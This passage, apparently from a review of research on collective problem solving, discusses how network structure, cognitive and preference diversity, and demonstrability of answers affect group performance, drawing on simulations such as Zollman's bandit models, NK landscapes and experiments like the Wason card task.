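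The number of links also affects how many neighbours an agent has from its own class. With 20 classes and four links, the average is 0.2, so most agents have no neighbour whose solutions reliably suit them. With 40 links, the average is about two. Each class then resembles a sparse network inside the dense one, and Lazer and Friedman found that sparse networks were best for complex problems. In a homogeneous population with 40 links each, a good solution can reach nearly everyone in two or three rounds. Part of the benefit of diversity may therefore come from slowing the spread of solutions, which an organisation could also achieve by reducing contact among similar people. Separating this effect from the other benefits of diversity would require comparing the dense diverse population with the best homogeneous one, whatever its number of links, because a network with 40 links is bad for a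 homogeneous population.

The finding that diversity needs dense networks probably applies to people who get different value from the same solution, not to people who only search differently. Gomez and Lazer's agents had only four links each, yet they did much better when the two types were mixed. The types searched differently but agreed on the value of every solution, so a solution found by one type was worth just as much to the other. Similarly, *Collaboration in Social Problem-Solving*, which reports a related simulation, found that diverse populations did better than homogeneous ones in both efficient and inefficient networks.

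Network structure made much less difference when Baumann and colleagues looked at the best or worst payoff in the population instead of the average. With 1,000 agents and only 32,768 possible solutions, the agents' starting solutions cover about 3% of them, so some agent is likely to do well whatever the network. The average is the right measure if everyone has to use a solution of their own, as clinics or schools do, but the best payoff matters more to a company that needs one good design.

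The agents in the diverse population never have to agree on one solution, either. Smaldino and colleagues note that most models of collective problem solving assume agents agree about quality, and warn that different perspectives can also lead to stalemate. Baumann and colleagues let their agents disagree, but each agent keeps whatever suits it best. A team that had to choose one solution for all 20 classes would have to compromise, which the simulation leaves out, and its average payoff would probably be lower.

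### Who can understand whom

People with different skills may also have trouble understanding one another. Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, studied this by varying which agents could interpret which others. They call an agent that can interpret few others a specialist and one that can interpret many a generalist. All the agents have the same searching ability, so the specialists have no deeper skill to make up for their narrowness. The ability to interpret others is related to cognitive diversity but isn't the same thing. A diverse team whose members have learned each other's vocabulary would count as generalists, while people who think alike but can't follow each other's work would count as specialists.

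Meluso and colleagues used 30 mathematical functions as tasks, rather than NK landscapes. The functions range from a simple average to surfaces with many peaks. A group has to set 32 numbers, divided equally among its members, so each agent in a group of eight sets four. An agent judges its progress by applying the function to its own numbers and those of the agents it can interpret. In a group of eight, a specialist with no links considers only its own four numbers, while a generalist who can interpret everyone considers all 32. They tested 18 networks and groups of two to 16 agents, in about 1.7 million trials.

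Averaged over all the tasks, the shape of the network hardly mattered. A typical feature, such as the share of possible links that existed, changed performance by 0.07 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the usual distance of a result from the average. The figures were larger for particular kinds of task:

| What the task demands | Effect of more links |
|---|---|
| Generating new solutions | +0.87 |
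| Choosing among alternatives | +0.97 |
| Coordinating interdependent actions | +1.60 |
| Negotiating between competing goals | −0.55 |

Groups of generalists seemed to do better at generating, choosing and coordinating. In negotiation, specialists did better when a few generalists mediated between them, the only result that favours mixing the two.

The sizes of these effects are misleading, however, because Meluso and colleagues calculated each one by adding the average effect of the network feature, its extra effect on that kind of task, and the effect of the task itself. A group could therefore seem to gain from its links on coordination tasks partly because groups score well on such tasks anyway. The comparisons of individual networks are safer evidence. They broadly show the same pattern, except that the network with every possible link did worse than expected on coordination tasks and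 better than expected on negotiation.

Meluso and colleagues also varied how far an agent could move its numbers in one step, as a share of the numbers' full range. The table compares groups of eight specialists with groups of eight generalists. The best possible score is 1.

| Largest move per step | Specialists' score | Generalists' score | Specialists' steps | Generalists' steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
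| 10% | 0.956 | 0.896 | 11 | 14 |
| 1% | 0.937 | 0.873 | 76 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.628 | 0.674 | 97 | 91 |

With the smallest moves, generalists scored higher and were faster. Each agent sees only a tiny part of the landscape, which is almost always a simple slope, and information about the others' numbers helps it judge which moves improve the whole group's score. Agents didn't need to interpret everyone to get this benefit. A network with half of the possible links reached 99.7% of the complete network's score, though it took longer. Many of these groups reached the 100-step limit before finishing, so the scores partly reflect speed.

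With the largest moves, specialists were better and faster. Meluso and colleagues attribute this to agents searching an area with many peaks, and to each additional neighbour giving an agent more numbers to consider with the same computing effort. This explanation doesn't fit easily with their description of the procedure, in which an agent changes only its own numbers. Another possible reason is that all the agents move at the same time. A generalist chooses the best response to the others' positions, but the further everyone can move in a step, the more out of date that response will be. A specialist doesn't have this problem because it ignores the others.

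## Uncertain options: multi-armed bandits and the time spent exploring

On an NK landscape, an agent learns a solution's exact value by trying it, but a doctor who gives a new drug to ten patients gets only a rough estimate of how well it works. If six of them recover, the drug may cure 60% of people, or it may cure 45% and these ten were lucky. Researchers model this kind of uncertainty as a multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, or arms, with different, unknown payout rates, and can learn about a machine only by playing it.

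A landscape is hard to search because the good solutions may be out of reach. A bandit usually has only a few arms, and anyone can play any of them, but noisy payoffs make it hard to tell which is best. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives an example of two arms whose payoffs never vary. One person tries both, and then everyone knows which is better. When payoffs vary, people have to decide how many bad results to accept before giving up on an option. If members differ on this, or don't all see the same results, the group may keep an option that a more uniform group would drop.

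### One shared test or three separate ones

Suppose three clinics use an old treatment that works for 50% of patients. A new treatment works for 55%, but nobody knows this yet. A clinic tries it on ten patients and drops it if fewer than half recover. The chance of this is 26% (the sum of C(10, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(10−k) for k = 0 to 4). So if one clinic runs the test and the other two copy its decision, all three drop the better treatment about one time in four. If each clinic runs its own test and acts on its own result, the chance that all three drop it is less than 2% (0.26³).

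The three clinics also treat three times as many patients, but that explains little of the difference. If they pool all 30 results and drop the treatment when fewer than 15 patients recover, they still drop it 23% of the time. Pooling gives a better estimate, but the clinics then make a single decision, so one unlucky set of results ends the testing everywhere. When each clinic decides separately, at least one nearly always continues, and its later results can show the others that they were wrong to stop.

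| True success rate of the new treatment | Lost after one shared test of 10 | Lost after pooling 30 results | Lost after three separate tests of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 26% | 23% | 1.8% |
| 65% | 9% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.001% |

At 80%, a single test is already so reliable that separate testing has almost nothing to add.

Separate verdicts are a disadvantage when the new treatment is worse than the old one. If it works for only 45% of patients, at least one clinic will continue with it after the first ten patients 87% of the time, compared with 36% if the clinics pool their results. That mistake tends to correct itself because the clinic keeps collecting evidence against the bad treatment, whereas a clinic that drops a good treatment collects no more evidence about it.

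### How well-connected researchers lose a good option

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem in groups of scientists. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) describes four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but each of them gets a mildly disappointing result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

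By Bayes' rule, each such result multiplies a researcher's odds by 0.4/0.6. The most optimistic researcher starts with odds of 66 to 34, or 1.94. After both results her odds are 0.86, a probability of 46%. The others fall to 18%, 30% and 32%. All four now prefer the old treatment, and because they learn nothing about the new one by working on the old one, they never go back. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have been 56%, and she would have run another round of tests.

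Zollman then simulated groups in which the old treatment succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. The agents know that the new treatment's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%, but not which. They start with random beliefs. In each round, every agent uses its preferred treatment 1,000 times, then updates its belief using its own results and those of the agents it is linked to. A run ends when everyone has given up on the new treatment, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

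He compared three networks. In the cycle, each agent sees the results of two neighbours. The wheel is a cycle in which one agent also has links to everyone, and in the complete network everyone sees everyone. The cycle was the most reliable but the slowest, while the complete network was the fastest but the least reliable. With ten agents, the cycle settled on the better treatment about 97% of the time and the complete network about 89%.

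Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six agents and found the same trade-off. Four of the five most reliable networks would have split in two if any link were removed, while the five fastest were complete or nearly so. When the new treatment produced disappointing results, four times as many agents switched in the complete six-agent network as in the most reliable one. When only one agent was still using the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it a round later. Sparse links help by slowing the group down, as they do in Lazer and Friedman's networks.

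Strong prior beliefs can have the same effect. In 2010 Zollman published a version of the model in which agents don't know the possible success rates in advance. An agent's initial belief works like a record of earlier trials. Suppose one agent starts as if it had seen three successes and two failures, and another as if it had seen 300 and 200. Both expect the new option to succeed 60% of the time. If each then sees four successes in ten trials, the first lowers its estimate to 47% and drops the option, while the second lowers its estimate only to 59.6% and keeps trying it.

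In Zollman's simulations each agent ran 1,000 trials per round, so a single round would outweigh even the second agent's record. Initial records of up to 1,000 successes and 1,000 failures barely changed the results. The complete network became the most reliable of the three only when the limit rose well above 3,000 of each, because its agents then no longer dropped an option too quickly. But groups with very strong beliefs and sparse links did badly, because their agents often hadn't agreed on either option after 10,000 rounds. Zollman calls the variety transient because it has to last long enough for the group to test its options and then disappear.

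The history of stomach ulcers includes both dangers. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success, but he couldn't get his results published. He kept using the treatment, but he was too isolated for others to learn about it. The idea returned only after Robin Warren observed the bacterium in 1979. He and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it causes ulcers. But one case chosen with hindsight can't establish how often this happens. If excess acid had been the main cause, as most researchers then believed, dropping the bacterial theory in 1954 would have saved much effort.

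### The narrow range where sparse links help

Zollman's new treatment is better by only one success in 1,000. Over 1,000 trials, chance typically moves the number of successes about 16 up or down. The better treatment therefore has fewer than 500 successes in 46% of 1,000-trial batches, so a single batch is weak evidence of which treatment is better.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings, running each one at least 10,000 times. The table shows the results for groups of ten as the new option's advantage grew, and how often a batch of 1,000 trials suggests that the worse option is better.

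| Success rate of the better option | Batches of 1,000 with fewer than 500 successes | Advantage of the cycle over the complete network |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | About 8 points |
| 51% | 25% | Under 2 points |
| 52.5% | 5% | None |

The advantage of sparse links also shrank when agents ran more trials per round and when groups were larger. With 100 agents and a success rate of 50.1%, the complete network settled on the better option 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle settled on it 100% of the time but took 1,977 rounds on average. Rosenstock and colleagues never found a setting in which the complete network was more reliable than the cycle. In most settings the two were equally reliable and the cycle was slower.

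The number of trials needed to detect an option's advantage explains these results. The advantage becomes as large as the typical chance error after about 0.25/a² trials, where a is the advantage as a fraction. That is 250,000 trials for an advantage of 0.1 percentage points, 2,500 for one point and 100 for five points. A five-point advantage is therefore hard to detect in a clinic with ten patients but easy to detect in a national register with 10,000. Sparse links help when each round supplies only a small part of the trials needed.

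Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that their results should lower confidence that sparse communication often helps real scientific communities. Because their models are so simplified, they don't claim to know whether real communities fall within the range where it helps. The share of settings in which an effect appears is weak evidence of how often people face those settings. The stakes also vary within the range. Choosing the worse treatment may lead to one more bad outcome per 1,000 patients when 1,000 trials are too few to reveal the better one, but it can lead to one more per 20 patients when ten trials are too few.

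Their more practical objection is that a group short of data shouldn't share less of it. It can instead require a minimum amount of evidence before anyone decides. If the three clinics each treated 100 patients and pooled the results, they would drop the better treatment only about 4% of the time. A group can also ask some members to keep testing options that look worse. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) modelled agents who usually choose the option with the best record but sometimes try the other one at random. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran this model, the cycle did better if agents explored 5% of the time, and the complete network did better if they explored 35% of the time. Members who explore enough on their own therefore lose nothing by sharing all their results. Both differences between the networks shrank as the better option became easier to identify.

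### Members who want or notice different things

The agents in these models share the same idea of success and differ only in their beliefs, but people also differ in what they like. *Diversity of preferences can increase collective welfare in sequential exploration problems* (Analytis, Stojic and colleagues, 2017) simulates 1,000 shoppers who choose one after another from 100 products. A product's value to a shopper is the sum of its quality, which is the same for everyone, and the shopper's own taste for it. The diversity of a market is the share of the variation in value that comes from taste.

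Shoppers look at products in order of popularity and take the first one whose value to them is above a fixed threshold. Each look slightly reduces their payoff. One look reveals a product's value to them exactly, unlike a pull in a noisy bandit. But shoppers still must choose between exploring and relying on what others have found, and each would prefer that someone else do the exploring.

If tastes are identical, the first shopper's choice suits everyone and nobody looks further. In one market that Analytis and colleagues simulated, values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, each look deducts 0.125 and the threshold is 0.78. The first shopper ends up with a product worth 1.35 on average. The other 999 copy that choice, although the best of the 100 products is worth about 2.5. When tastes vary a little, some later shoppers dislike the popular product, look further and find a better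 one, which may then become popular itself. The average value after deductions for looking was highest when taste accounted for about 20% of the variation. It was lowest when taste accounted for all of it, because shoppers could then learn nothing from popularity.

Immorlica, Mao and Tzamos (2019), in *Diversity and Exploration in Social Learning*, analysed a similar market mathematically. Their shoppers know the quality of every product that earlier shoppers examined, and they search in the best possible way. If s is the share of variation that comes from taste and T is the number of shoppers so far, the average value per shopper is roughly

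√(1 − s) × √(2 ln(1 + s ln T))

where ln is the natural logarithm and the true value differs from this by no more than a constant that depends on the cost of looking. The first part of the formula falls as tastes become more diverse, because other people's experience is then a worse guide. The second part rises, because the population examines more products. If s is 0 or 1, the formula gives zero, which means that the average value stops improving however many shoppers there are. For anything in between it keeps growing, though very slowly.

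The best level of diversity therefore depends on how long the search lasts. For the first few shoppers, similar tastes are best because exploration hasn't yet helped. Later, more diverse populations do better. In simulations, a population in which taste accounted for 6% of the variation was the first to overtake the uniform one, and a population with 25% later overtook both. A population with 56% was still behind the one with 25% after a million rounds.

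In theory, less diverse populations regain the lead once they too have examined enough products. But by the formula, the population with 6% would overtake the one with 25% only when the number of shoppers had more than 1,700 digits. Immorlica and colleagues treat this last stage as irrelevant in practice.

Great diversity of tastes can be best when a few products are so good that everyone recognises them. Suppose one product in 5,000 is worth 1,000 to everybody, and each look costs 0.2. The chance of finding such a product adds only 0.2 to the expected value of a look, just enough to cover its cost. If shoppers' tastes have nothing else in common, they can't learn much from one another's choices, so each of them examines at least one new product. After 15,000 shoppers, the chance that someone has found the exceptional product is 95%, and every later shopper can choose it. A population with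 more similar tastes settles early on ordinary products and may miss the exceptional one for far longer.

Differences in taste are not the same as differences in how people think about a problem. Differences in taste help in these markets because they stop people from settling on the same product too early, and because each shopper can keep a personal favourite. As with the skill classes of Baumann and colleagues, the group doesn't have to choose one solution for everyone, as a hospital would if it had to pick a single treatment.

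Members may also differ in how well they notice success. Gordon, Rolf and Tambe (2024), in *Combining Diverse Information for Coordinated Action*, give the example of rangers searching a park for animal traps. Suppose one ranger finds 30% of the traps and another finds 10%. If the first patrols an area where the chance of a trap is 30%, and the second an area where it is 90%, each finds something on 9% of patrols. A manager who ignores the difference between the rangers will conclude that the areas are equally dangerous.

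Gordon and colleagues designed a method for a manager who knows each ranger's detection rate. It corrects each result for the ranger's detection rate and gives more weight to results from better rangers. It then sends the best ranger to the most promising area, the next best to the next most promising, and so on. It gives areas with few patrols a generous estimate so that rangers don't neglect them. Its advantage over methods that ignore differences between agents tended to grow as agents became more varied. When all agents were identical, an ordinary method that pools everyone's results did best.

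This shows the value of taking differences into account, but it doesn't test whether a mixed team beats a uniform one, because Gordon and colleagues measured how far each team fell short of its own best possible performance. They found, however, that their method's advantage grew when they added rangers who found only 10% of traps, because these rangers helped explore while the better ones patrolled the areas with the most traps.

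Sharing more information didn't always improve results either. When there were more arms than agents, a method that used a single agent's results for each arm sometimes did better than the one that combined all the agents' results. Gordon and colleagues think this may be because their formula overstates the remaining uncertainty when it combines several agents' results. If so, this result doesn't show that sharing itself does harm.

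### Better answers that take longer

Sparse links, stubborn beliefs and varied tastes all keep a group from settling too soon. Smaldino and colleagues argue more generally that any mechanism that prolongs transient diversity improves the solution a group finally agrees on, but makes the group take longer to reach it. A mechanism can prolong diversity by widening the range of solutions that members try or by slowing the spread of the best one so far.

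They list eight such mechanisms, and a diversity of search methods is only one of them. The others include miscopying, reluctance to switch and infrequent contact. In James March's model, for example, an organisation formed a more accurate picture of its environment when its members were slower to adopt its official beliefs. Another model and a related experiment use a game in which players mix ingredients into remedies, and successful remedies become ingredients for better ones. No fully connected group of players got past the game's dead ends, but more than half of the partly connected groups did.

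Some distrust between groups can help in the same way, because each group goes on testing what the other has dismissed. In one bandit model, though, a dominant group completely ignored the results of a marginalised group, which used the results of both. The dominant group kept its variety of beliefs for longer but was less likely to reach the right answer than a similar group without the bias, while the marginalised group was more likely to reach it.

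Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how long the chosen treatment will be used. Suppose a fast group settles on a treatment after one month and is right 80% of the time, while a slow group takes ten months and is right 95% of the time. Until a group settles, half its patients get the better treatment. Over H months, patients get the better treatment for an average of 0.5 + 0.8(H − 1) months in the fast group and 5 + 0.95(H − 10) months in the slow group. The two are equal when H is 28. If a still better treatment is likely to replace both within two years, the fast group does more good on average, even though it is four times as likely to choose the wrong treatment.

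Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also warn that mechanisms that create diversity can do harm when they keep scientists from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. Smaldino and colleagues set aside how long groups take and focus on the quality of their solutions, so they don't show how much diversity a group should have.

Their claim about "any mechanism" is also too strong, as their own exceptions show. On simple problems, the group only needs to spread a solution that someone will soon find. Strong distrust can leave a group permanently divided, and conflicting interests can undermine cooperation. The effects of these mechanisms also don't simply add up. According to *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), groups do best when their network and their way of copying push in opposite directions, as they did in Barkoczi and Galesic's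 model. People may also need such mechanisms less than simulated agents do. In one large experiment on complex tasks, fully connected groups did best because their members kept trying different things even though they could see one another's results.

### Links within and between groups

A group that communicates too little may keep trying a good option without ever adopting it. In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) looked for the right amount of communication by extending Zollman's 2010 model to groups of up to 96 agents. The model's two arms succeed 50% and 49% of the time, and each agent plays one arm once per round. They varied the network's density (the share of possible links between agents that exist) and recorded how many agents preferred the better arm after 2,000 and 10,000 rounds.

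After 2,000 rounds, sparser networks did better only in groups of eight or fewer. Groups of 12 or more did best with about 35% of possible links, which in a group of 48 means each agent sees about 16 others. After 10,000 rounds, sparser networks did better in groups of up to 12, and larger groups did best with about 20% of possible links. More time favours sparser networks because good results have longer to spread.

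This is compatible with Rosenstock and colleagues' finding that a cycle of 100 agents always reached the right answer. Their simulations ran until the agents agreed, while Jonard and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of rounds. It takes about 2,500 trials to distinguish a one-point advantage from chance, and an agent working alone for 2,000 rounds has only 2,000. An agent that also sees the results of 16 others has up to 34,000. A large, sparsely connected group may therefore do badly if it has to decide early, even if it would eventually reach the right answer.

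Networks with the same average performance can also differ in risk. In groups of 48 after 2,000 rounds, about 80% of agents on average preferred the better arm, both in the sparsest networks and in networks with 78% of the possible links. In the sparse networks, most agents were right in nearly every run and a minority were wrong. In the dense ones, all the agents were right in roughly three runs out of four and all were wrong in the rest. Jonard and colleagues therefore consider the dense network much riskier. A vote at the end could improve the sparse network's results, since the majority was nearly always right, but it would not help the dense network, because every agent preferred the worse arm in its bad runs.

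They then divided 96 agents into close-knit groups and redirected some of the links at random to agents elsewhere. Groups of 12 to 24 agents with about 10% of links redirected had the best results after 2,000 rounds. In a group of 16, each agent then has one or two contacts outside and about 14 inside. Each group quickly agrees on which arm is better, and the outside links let groups that chose the better arm correct those that didn't. Good results spread too slowly when no links were redirected, and the groups stopped being separate when many more than 10% were. These groups resemble the "hot houses" that Gomez and Lazer recommend.

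Jonard and colleagues' agents all learn in the same way, so these figures concern network structure, not cognitive diversity. They also come from one pair of success rates, and changing only the number of rounds moved the best density from 35% to 20%. In a survey of such models, Zollman (2025) likewise concludes that a network's structure has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe, because the relationship depends partly on the learning problem.

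## Whether the group can recognise a better answer

Agents on Hong and Page's ring or on an NK landscape see at once which of two solutions is worth more. LiCalzi and Surucu (2012) state this assumption explicitly in *The Power of Diversity over Large Solution Spaces*, where every agent correctly compares all the solutions it examines. People testing a drug, by contrast, can disagree for a long time about whether it works, though data from enough patients will settle the question.

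Their example has six solutions, worth 1 to 6, in a grid. The top row holds 1 and 2, the middle row 3 and 4, and the bottom row 6 and 5. One agent thinks horizontally. He can find the better solution in his current row but can't move to another row. His teammate thinks vertically and can move only between 1 and 3 and between 4 and 5. If they start from 1, he finds 2 and she finds 3. He then moves from 3 to 4, she moves from 4 to 5, and he moves from 5 to 6. Alone, he would have stopped at 2 and she at 3.

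They succeed partly because they tell each other everything they find. If he had mentioned only the 2, his best solution, it would not have helped her. They also have to know that the 6 is the best solution. If they found all six solutions but had to pick one at random, they would average 3.5. The horizontal thinker, who only compares two solutions in the same row, would do better alone, averaging 4 over the six starting points.

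LiCalzi and Surucu prove that if two agents' ways of grouping the solutions are random, the chance that the pair always finds the best solution approaches 100% as the number of solutions grows. Neither agent can always find it alone. The chance for the pair is 38% with three solutions and 48% with five. In real life, though, longer lists of candidates are usually harder to judge.

### Puzzles and strategy choices

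Research on groups distinguishes intellective tasks, which have a correct answer, from judgemental tasks, on which the group has to reach a consensus. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin treated these as two ends of a scale. A task's place on it depends on its demonstrability, which is how easily a member who has the right answer can show the others that it is right. Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions for this in 1986:

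- The members agree on a system of ideas for solving the problem, such as algebra.
- They have enough information to solve it.
- Members who can't solve it know enough to recognise a right answer.
- Members who can solve it have the ability, the motivation and the time to explain their answer.

A sudoku meets all four. A player who can't finish the grid can still check someone else's in a minute. Suppose instead that the owners of a bakery are deciding whether to open a second shop or sell online. One of the two would probably earn more, but the owners may disagree about whether earnings are what matters, and they can't yet get the information they need. The owner with the better idea has no way to prove it at the meeting. So one success is enough on a disjunctive task only if the others recognise it.

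### When the answer is easy to show

In the Wason card problem, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Most choose the vowel and the even number. The right choice is the vowel and the odd number, because a vowel behind the odd number would break the rule and nothing behind the even number could. Few people work this out alone, but most can follow the explanation.

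In the 500 conversations that Karadzhov and colleagues analysed, members answered alone, discussed the problem online and then answered again. They scored a quarter of a point for each card they correctly chose or rejected, and the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.72, a gain of about half a card per person. In 44% of the groups where somebody finished with the right answer, nobody had started with it, so those groups did more than pass on a member's solution.

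Groups that started with more varied answers improved more, whether or not one of those answers was right. Variety also explains the result for group size, which added no significant predictive power once Karadzhov and colleagues accounted for the number of different starting answers (p = 0.81). But this is transient diversity, since two people who reason alike may still pick different cards. The study is also observational, and Karadzhov and colleagues suspect that varied discussion and success each contribute to the other. Groups whose members asked one another for reasons discussed more solutions (a correlation of 0.41), and the correlation was weaker for asking for solutions (0.26).

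*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) reports an experiment in which people had to work out which letter stood for which number, and learned after each guess whether it was right. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals. Groups of three did as well as groups of five, and both did better than pairs.

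On some tasks, group members can demonstrate that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. If a hidden rule produces the sequence 2, 4, 8, they can show that the rule isn't "add two each time", but not whether it is to double the number or to add two, then four, then six. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) compared groups of four with four individuals on rule-finding problems. The groups matched the best individual at avoiding rules that the evidence excluded, but only the second-best at finding the correct rule. This fits the idea that a member with the correct rule often needed a second member's support before the group would adopt it.

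### When few people can check

A problem can be hard to solve but easy to check. Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018), in *The more the merrier?*, compared two puzzles that were about equally hard to solve. One was to draw a loop through a network that visits every point exactly once, which anyone can check by tracing it. The other was to find a move that guarantees a win in a game where two players take turns extending a path and the first to reach a dead end loses. Checking a move means considering every possible reply, every answer to that reply, and so on. After trying a puzzle alone, people judged a right answer, a wrong answer and their own.

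| | Loop puzzle | Path game |
|---|---|---|
| Solved it alone | 19% | 17% |
| Non-solvers who accepted the right answer | 88% | 36% |
| Non-solvers who rejected the wrong answer | 94% | 45% |

Amir and colleagues used these figures to simulate nominal groups that choose by majority vote. Larger groups did better on the loop puzzle, but on the path game performance peaked at 12 members and then fell.

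The fall comes from the voting. If people who solve the game always recognise the right move, about 47% of all members will accept it. The chance that somebody in a group of three has found the right move is 44%, and in a group of 101 it is almost 100%. But the chance that a majority would accept it drops from 46% with three members to 28% with 101 and 3% with 1,001. Amir and colleagues show that larger groups keep improving only if a non-solver judges answers correctly with a probability above

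(0.5 − S) / (1 − S)

where S is the share of people who can solve the problem. For the path game this is about 40%.

Members of these simulated groups never spoke, so nobody who had solved the game could explain the winning move. Discussion might have raised the 36%, or let a confident member who had lost persuade the rest. Amir and colleagues suggest having a separate panel of experts choose among a crowd's answers. Their study varied group size, not diversity, but a diverse group may also have trouble recognising the right answer. It is more likely to include someone who has that answer, but members who think differently from that person may find it harder to follow.

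A group can sometimes make its answer easier to check by breaking it into steps. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes an experiment in which some groups learned to divide a numerical estimate into smaller ones, while others were told only to share their first estimates. The groups that divided the problem were more accurate, by a small to medium margin (0.26 standard deviations). People who used the method alone did not gain in the same way, perhaps because nobody else was there to question a doubtful step.

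### Choosing between two options

When members of a group disagree about which of two options is correct, one of them must be right, so the group doesn't need to search for the answer, only to work out whom to believe. Confidence can be a poor guide. The Psychologist gives the example of whether Zurich or Bern has more inhabitants. Most people say Bern because it is the capital, but Zurich has more. On questions that mislead most people, a pair does best by taking the answer of its less confident member.

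Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer (2012), in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, simulated groups that vote on questions such as which of two flowers has more nectar. Each agent checks one cue at a time and decides by the first cue on which the flowers differ. If the flowers smell the same, but A has the better shape and B the better colour, an agent that checks smell and then colour picks B, while one that checks smell and then shape picks A. Skilled agents check the cues in order of reliability, and unskilled ones check them in random order.

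The skilled agents all made the same choices, so a group of them did no better than one. Groups of five or more unskilled agents outperformed the skilled agents when the cues were about equally reliable. But when some cues were much more reliable than others, even 100 unskilled agents did much worse than a single skilled one.

The skilled group's weakness was that its members were identical, as in the proof of Hong and Page's theorem. When Luan and colleagues had each skilled agent learn the order of the cues from its own small sample, the agents learned different orders. Groups of five skilled agents then beat unskilled groups even where the cues were similar, but they lost that lead once every agent had learned the true order.

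*Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* (Duijf, 2026) models small groups that discuss a question before deciding. Each agent consults a few sources, which may point to the wrong option. In one example, three agents each consult three of 18 sources. The experts all choose from the four best sources, so their choices overlap heavily, while the diverse agents have no source in common. The table shows how often each team is right if it pools its evidence, follows the majority and tosses a coin to break ties.

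| Reliability of the sources | Experts | Diverse team |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 60%, fourteen at 59% | 65% | 71–72% |
| Four at 90%, fourteen at 50% | 97% | 50–90% |

In the first row, nine decent sources beat four that are only slightly better. In the second, the diverse team's result depends on how many of the good sources it uses. Even with all four, it is right only 90% of the time, because its five useless sources count as much in the discussion as the good ones. If its members knew which sources to trust, they would ignore those five and match the experts. The experts' lead over a team with all four good sources therefore comes from the assumption that the group can't tell good evidence from bad. Duijf gave all evidence equal weight for simplicity and mentions agents who judge their sources as a possible extension.

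In the main simulations, teams of nine agents each used five of 13 or 17 sources, whose reliabilities were spread evenly over a range of 20 percentage points. Diverse teams won when the average reliability was 70% or 75%, and experts won when it was 55% or 60%. At 65%, the experts were slightly ahead in most cases. Letting agents share their evidence, instead of only their opinions, changed which team won in only one case. The experts agreed so often that their team was at most 1.7 points better than its best member.

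Duijf concludes that diversity wins mainly when the problem is easy or the agents are already competent, which is nearly the opposite of the standard claim. When sources are barely better than a coin toss, consulting more of them adds mostly noise, and if their average accuracy is 55%, some are wrong more often than right. People get stuck on hard search problems, and a partner with other methods can free them. But a choice between two options is hard when the evidence is poor, and a partner may only bring more poor evidence.

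### Members who judge by different standards

The members of a group may never agree on what counts as success. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, give the example of scientists studying photosynthesis. Justus von Liebig proposed a model of it in 1843 to improve crops, and Adolf Baeyer proposed another in 1870 to explain the role of formaldehyde. Scientists found both models valuable until the 1920s.

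Michelini and Osorio simulated 30 scientists on an NK landscape with ten choices. The scientists can value the same solution differently, as in Baumann and colleagues' skill classes, but here they can differ by degrees. A diversity coefficient sets the chance that they disagree about the score of any one element, from 0, where they have the same standards, to 1, where they disagree about everything. The scientists either share only the approach they currently use, or also share the last one they tried, even if they rejected it. Success is the scientists' average satisfaction, with each judging by their own standards.

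Scientists with different standards did best when all were in contact with one another and also shared their rejected attempts. One scientist's rejected attempt could be what another was looking for, as the horizontal thinker's worthless 1 was for his teammate. Michelini and Osorio call this proxy serendipity. Sparse networks can lose good ideas permanently, because an approach that is no use to the scientist in between never reaches the colleague who would have valued it. Among scientists with the same standards, sparse networks only delay good ideas, and sharing rejected attempts makes almost no difference.

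Under these conditions, diverse communities overtook uniform ones once the diversity coefficient reached about 0.3. The uniform communities in this comparison used a sparse network, which suits them best on complex problems, so they didn't lose merely because they had too many links. But the diverse communities were behind for the first 30 to 40 rounds. At a coefficient of 0.3, they also needed a wide enough range of views to win. They won if scientists who disagreed about an element had up to ten views to choose from, but lost if there were only two.

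The benefit disappeared when Michelini and Osorio picked one scientist's standards at random and scored everyone by them. Diverse communities then never beat uniform ones, and did worse the more their members disagreed. So differences in standards help only when each person can keep their own solution, as Liebig and Baeyer could. Michelini and Osorio also leave out the effort of reporting failed attempts, for which scientists get little credit, and the likely misunderstandings between people with different standards.

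### Variety among the options

Rejected attempts are useful because they give colleagues more to choose from. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) distinguish variety among the options from variety among the people searching. Diverse searchers can make up for a lack of individual ability because the group tries more moves. Diverse options and the ability to judge them are useful only in combination.

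Suppose a firm can adopt one of three practices, worth 5, 6 and 7. A random choice is worth 6 on average and the best choice 7, so good judgement adds 1. If all three were worth two more, judgement would still add 1. If they were worth 2, 6 and 10, it would add 4.

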